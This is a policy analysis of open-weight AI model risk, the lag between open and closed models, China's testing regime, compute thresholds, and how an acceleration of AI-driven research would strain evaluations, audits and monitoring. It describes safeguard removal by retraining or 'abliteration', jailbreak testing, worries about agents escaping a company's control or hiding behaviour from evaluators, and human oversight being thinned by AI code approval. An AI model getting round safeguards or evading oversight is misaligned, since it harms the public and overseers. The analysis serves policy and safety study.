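After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't recall the model, monitor its use, ban users or improve its safeguards, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. A European Commission order to take the model off the market couldn't retrieve downloaded copies either, so a test before publication is the last chance to withhold the model.

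The safeguards that evaluators test at release may not last. People who have the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, or use "abliteration", which finds the internal signal behind refusals and removes it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and CAISI notes that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

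A useful rule for open-weight models would require testing the most dangerous version that a competent user could make. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 this way, because it left the model's built-in safeguards on.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo because the model never learns the material. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed dangerous cyber data, but its model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. General programming skill is probably enough for a lot of hacking. Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary skills.

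Z.ai took a more promising approach with GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A law could require such a delay, during which the developer could still decide not to release the weights. Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests, but not to fix all the software that a dangerous model could attack.

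### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models as the time since the best closed models performed as well as today's best open ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer estimates, which show somewhat longer lags.

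| Who measured | When | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's cyber capability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
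| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the measurements cover different abilities and models. UK AISI warns that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so a regulator can't use them to draw conclusions about biological weapons. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

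Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* argues that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results also suggest that they understate it. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private programming benchmark that CAISI built, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The gap is smaller on the science questions partly because that benchmark is nearly saturated.

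A test by the Israeli firm A Security, however, suggests that for some kinds of attack there may be no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although these figures exclude some costs of a full scan. The test included no Anthropic models.

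Governments can also influence the lag. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that these changes could lengthen the lag to about nine months, though several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

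### What a few months are worth

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a capability that an American developer withheld in April would be openly available between August and November. UK AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, provides a rough check. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take it over. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in one of 10 attempts in July. The assessment came out days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights.

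Kimi K3 was less than four months behind judged by its best attempt, but more than five months behind judged by its average. On average it reached step 17, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already reached step 16. Officials worried about a single successful attack should pay more attention to the best attempt.

Withholding a model therefore mostly gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose an openly available capability does 10 units of harm a month until defenders are ready, and they need six months. If it became available immediately, the harm would be 60 units. A four-month delay would reduce this to 20, and a seven-month delay would prevent it entirely. But if defenders need two years, a four-month delay only reduces the harm from 240 to 200. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, it only postpones the harm.

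Software companies can often fix a flaw within months, but the fix also has to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. A model half a year behind the frontier can evidently still be useful to an attacker.

A low price can also make a weaker model more dangerous. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 70 succeeded. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

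Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic cited in the article, argues that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Having a few months to prepare probably helps less in biology, where new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders could take years.

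### Testing without permission

Open weights let governments test a model without anyone's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai couldn't refuse access or see the private test questions. CAISI then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes an earlier evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. CAISI has since evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The White House's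 instruction in June to stop publishing assessments evidently still allowed the publication of results for Chinese models, because those for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model thoroughly only after its developer publishes the weights, though, and by then nobody can recall it. Before publication, they depend on the developer's own servers. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on one benchmark. Officials also can't learn from the weights whether a Chinese company's internal agents have escaped its control or what the company plans to train next. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, aren't open-weight.

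Speed is another problem. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the release, and the joint test of Kimi K3 took seven days. Three days might be enough to run ready-made tests, but it wouldn't be enough to search for hidden behaviour, which the House Homeland Security Committee fears ordinary evaluations may miss.

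### What China tests for

Chinese developers also have to pass tests, but mostly for different dangers. Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and its model must give acceptable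 answers to at least 90% of those drawn. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

These requirements are more specific than any American law on frontier models because they set a pass mark. But the pass mark applies to what a chatbot says, not to the capabilities that a severe-risk evaluation measures. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still be able to take over a company's network. The 2024 document told companies to watch for longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with weapons, but it set no pass mark for them.

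The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, which leaves out most internal use. And testing a Chinese chatbot with its filters on shows little about a copy of the weights that someone has modified abroad. Still, China already has a process that companies must complete before launching a service, so it could probably add tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons more easily than the United States could create a process from scratch.

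### Models below the threshold

Laws that define frontier models by training compute can miss capable models, whether foreign or domestic. Epoch AI's estimates show that training compute has become a poor measure of danger.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Capabilities Index score | Above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above California's 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | Yes | No |
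| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of the training compute. Grok 4 scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 but used about 86 times as much training compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so GPT-5 may in fact be above California's threshold.

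Better algorithms explain part of this. Distillation may explain some of the rest, because a count of a model's own training operations leaves out the computing power used to train the stronger model it learned from.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that the threshold was meant to rise so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. But it would have to fall to keep covering equally dangerous models. Even at the slow end of Barnett's range, where algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> set in 2023 would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. That would cover both Chinese models in the table, but also many smaller developers.

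The EU partly addresses the risk from models below its computing-power threshold by letting the Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk. Other governments could identify such models with a quick capability test and use computing power only to decide which developers must notify the government before training.

### What governments can share

The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other governments formed a network of AI institutes in 2024 to improve and compare their tests. China isn't a member. Such cooperation can be quick. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the American and British governments took a week to run the same tests and publish one set of results. But in September the White House asked American companies to delay UK AISI's access to their newest models, so the two governments may find it easier to test a Chinese model together than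 an American one.

Wider cooperation faces a similar problem. In August the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

The United States and China have started talking about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear from public reports whether the two governments have shared any test results.

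Barnett suggests that the two governments exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on what their internal models can do. This would build trust for a later agreement on verified limits, but both would probably consider the information sensitive. Advance notice of open-weight releases might be an easier start, since criminals can use a published model against either country. Each government could share its conclusions about a model without revealing the attack methods it found in testing.

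Mistrust may prevent even that. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and getting no clear answer.

The United States has some leverage over Chinese developers because they still want American chips. Belfield has proposed that countries without certified AI regulation should lose access to advanced chips. That would give foreign developers a reason to accept tests that American law can't impose on them. The leverage will shrink if Chinese chips improve, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's.

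## How much time the measures would have if progress speeds up

It takes time to test a model, report the result and decide how to respond. Leading companies now release a new model every few months, so officials who learn of a danger in one model usually have some time before a more capable one arrives. If AI systems did most AI research, the gap between models could shrink until measures that work today came too late. The gap hasn't clearly begun to shrink, but most of the evidence comes from the companies.

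### From a warning to a dangerous successor

If a developer's tests show that its new model can complete half the steps of a serious cyberattack, that result is a warning about the next model. But the developer can also use the new model to help build the next one. AI agents write code, run experiments and find better training methods, so the same chips produce a more capable model. That model is better at research, so the next step takes less time. Clymer and colleagues describe another route, in which a model generates training data, learns from it and becomes better at generating more.

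Faster progress would shorten the warning that evaluations give. In an invented example, a new model takes 180 days to build: 90 days of coding and analysis, 60 of waiting for experiments and training runs, and 30 of human decisions. Meanwhile, officials need 100 days to test the current model, agree on a response and put it into effect, so they finish 80 days before the new model arrives. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the new model arrives after 99 days, one day before the officials finish.

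The process might not run away, because with the same numbers the successor would still take 90 days even if coding and analysis took no time. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI approve the code, but people would then have fewer chances to notice a problem.

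A shortage of computing power may be harder to overcome. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A company that gained 100,000 AI researchers would have to share the same chips among them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

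AI will probably speed up some kinds of research much more than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect agents to find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Agents should do better at improving prompts and tools, where they can try many ideas cheaply. Some of these gains will run out. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, research can at most double its speed. Progress may therefore speed up only for a while, but even that could produce a dangerous model before officials were ready.

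Politics could also slow AI progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep getting faster without more staff or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". This could happen while people still did some of the research. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it, because progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

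In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given ability) divided by the growth in research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of AI capability
- the number of points that capability gains as algorithms become more efficient

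They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They set the first quantity at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, which means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The remaining quantity must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

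The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point.

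This is only mildly reassuring, because the 9% is an average and recent gains may be much larger than early ones. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 3%, a fourfold gain would require the last eight to raise it by about 15% each, which is right at the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% average exceeds it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers companies would need to share.

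In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors similarly write that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also speed up in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than to improve all abilities at once. Hacking is probably one of these tasks, because a computer can test whether an exploit works. Biology depends more on slow laboratory work. Governments might therefore have much less time to respond to new cyber capabilities than to biological ones.

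### What companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. The index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

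OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change. It says that the company's agents did less work than its human researchers before June, but 3.1 working days of effort for every human working day by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day.

| What the company measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
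| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: how often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025 | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI: days of agent work per day of human work | Less than 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI: share of research computing power that coding agents use | Level six months earlier | 100 times as much by July 2026 |

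Every figure in the table is self-reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Companies may also want to report a high number to impress investors or a low one to keep regulators away.

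Most of these figures also measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. If the index measured working time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The work that Claude shares with people would add an unknown amount to this speedup. OpenAI says the overall pace of research will probably grow more slowly than its measures of agent use. People still do nearly all of OpenAI's high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

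Outside checks have been limited. METR reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The latest check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take a good deal on trust. Seeing the redacted evidence wouldn't settle everything either, because much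 of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What forecasters expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 under some tentative extrapolations, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

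Other forecasters expect slower progress. In a pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100.

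These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an acceleration in AI research requires great ability in only one field. AI could transform its own development in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher for many years. A government that waits to prepare for acceleration until general intelligence seems close might start far too late. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

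### What each delay costs

METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate, gives a rough way to compare delays with the pace of progress. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Anthropic and UK AISI have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, but a later correction cut some recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the actual doubling time may be longer.

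The increase over a delay is a factor of 2<sup>(delay ÷ doubling time)</sup>. For an 18-month delay and a four-month doubling time, that is 2<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 23.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours to report an incident | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.02-fold |
| A 30-day government review | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
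| Three months between California's internal-use summaries | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| A year between audits | 3-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 6-fold | 23-fold | About 70-fold |
| A European case that takes two years | 11-fold | 64-fold | About 300-fold |

These numbers extrapolate beyond what current tests can reliably measure. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is about the limit of METR's current tasks. From there, a 6-fold rise would mean tasks that take a person more than two working weeks, a 23-fold rise about nine weeks, and a 70-fold rise about seven months. Nobody has a good set of tests for work that long. A longer time horizon also doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor.

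The table may understate the problem if progress speeds up, because it assumes that doubling times stay fixed. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon would then grow about 51-fold over 18 months instead of 23-fold. If the pattern continued, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months. That is impossible, so one of the bottlenecks would have to slow progress before then, but this might happen long after the models had become dangerous.

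### Measures that can keep up

The table suggests that short reviews waste little time at any of these speeds. A 30-day review becomes a problem when companies finish models faster than officials can review them. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, officials would be reviewing one of its models a quarter of the time. If it finished one every 30 days, they would always be reviewing one, and if it finished one every 15 days, they would always be reviewing two.

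Continuous access helps because evaluators don't have to wait for a finished model or a reporting date. Embedded evaluators could compare each checkpoint with the last one and ask about any sudden improvement. But human reviewers can't read faster to match the pace of AI. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Its offline monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases a week reached a person, Mint reports. Evaluators will need AI tools to keep up, and good reasons to trust those tools. Clymer and colleagues warn developers against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling case that the AI is trustworthy.

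Preset triggers save the time otherwise spent arguing about whether to respond, but they must come early enough for the response to take effect. Suppose a response takes six months to put into effect. If the dangerous ability doubles every seven months, officials must act when it reaches about 55% of the level they want to avoid. If it doubles every four months, they must act at about 35%, and if it doubles every 89 days, at about 24%. Faster progress requires a larger safety margin, so the trigger should automatically move to a lower level of ability if the pace increases.

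Triggers also have to cover the right activity. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction may have made the research safer, but it barely reduced total training. A trigger meant to gain time would also need to limit what the company does with its other models, or make the company wait before using new models for research.

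Reports on AI-led research can keep up with faster progress if specific events trigger them. A company could be required to report within days when AI begins to lead a new kind of work, such as choosing experiments, or when its latest model makes research much faster. If reports came on a fixed schedule, more would happen between them as development sped up.

### Measures that would fall behind

If AI abilities doubled every four months, they would grow eight-fold between one of Illinois' annual audits and the next, so the first audit's findings about a model's abilities would be out of date. An annual audit could still check things that change more slowly, such as whether the company keeps honest records and gives its safety staff enough authority.

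Rules that officials revise through a slow procedure have the same weakness. The yearly advice on the definitions in California's law, for example, has no effect until legislators act on it. An agency could change definitions faster if the legislature let it make temporary changes, subject to later review. Fixed tests can also fall behind. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have risen about 2.4-fold in that period.

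Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why institutions would struggle if progress in general sped up. Technology can move faster, but people would still need as much time to sleep, discuss decisions and gain experience. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

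AI could also help governments respond faster. Forethought recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to governments' use of advanced AI and building tools that improve collective decisions. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on safety as well as capabilities. So far, safety gets a small share of the resources. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

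Time spent preparing before progress speeds up is probably more useful than time gained during the acceleration. While models still take months to build, governments can hire evaluators, agree on what should trigger action and settle who may issue an emergency order.

### How to tell that acceleration has begun

The clearest sign that AI is speeding up research would be faster progress without faster growth in staff and chips. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on the Capabilities Index in one year and 15 in the next, while its staff and computing power grow at the same rate in both years. AI's contribution to research would then be a likely explanation. Without the figures for staff and chips, an outsider couldn't tell whether AI had contributed more or the company had simply spent more. This distinction matters a lot because frontier companies' staff has grown two- or threefold a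 year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would also show whether AI speeds up progress in capabilities more than in safety, and whether human oversight can keep pace. The table lists some of the most useful indicators and what outsiders can see today.

| Indicator | What it would help to show | What companies disclose |
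|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | How much still depends on people | Anthropic publishes an index |
| Extra productivity from each new model | Whether the feedback is close to sustaining itself | Some staff surveys |
| Computing power for training, experiments, agents and safety | Which bottleneck is binding, and whether safety work keeps up | Partial figures from Anthropic and OpenAI |
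| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Whether training methods are improving faster | Very little, so outsiders rely on estimates, which are weak for models since 2024 |
| How long agents work without human help | How much oversight people still have | OpenAI publishes how often people intervene |
| Scores of internal models on research tasks | How far private models are ahead of public ones | Some results, usually around a release |

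Research benchmarks are useful only while models still fail parts of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies regularly report scores on two harder tests, but note that the best models may be close to saturating these too.

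No law clearly requires companies to give governments this set of indicators. The EU's Code of Practice calls for information on how a company uses a model to develop other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor California's law specifies what a company must provide about internal use. A company could comply with both without reporting how much AI had accelerated its research. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap, but Congress hasn't passed it. Some officials may learn more through private agreements.

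*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme acceleration in AI progress may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It adds that evidence about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, so this requirement might meet less resistance than others.

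A randomised trial would give better evidence than another staff survey. A company could randomly assign half of its research teams to its newest model and keep the other half on the previous one for a month, then compare how much useful work each group finished. If the newest model scored two points higher and its teams got 5% more done, the gain would be about 2.5% per point, far below Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold of 15% per point. If its teams got 30% more done, the gain would be close to that threshold, and officials would have good reason to move from scheduled reports to continuous access and to tighten any preset triggers.
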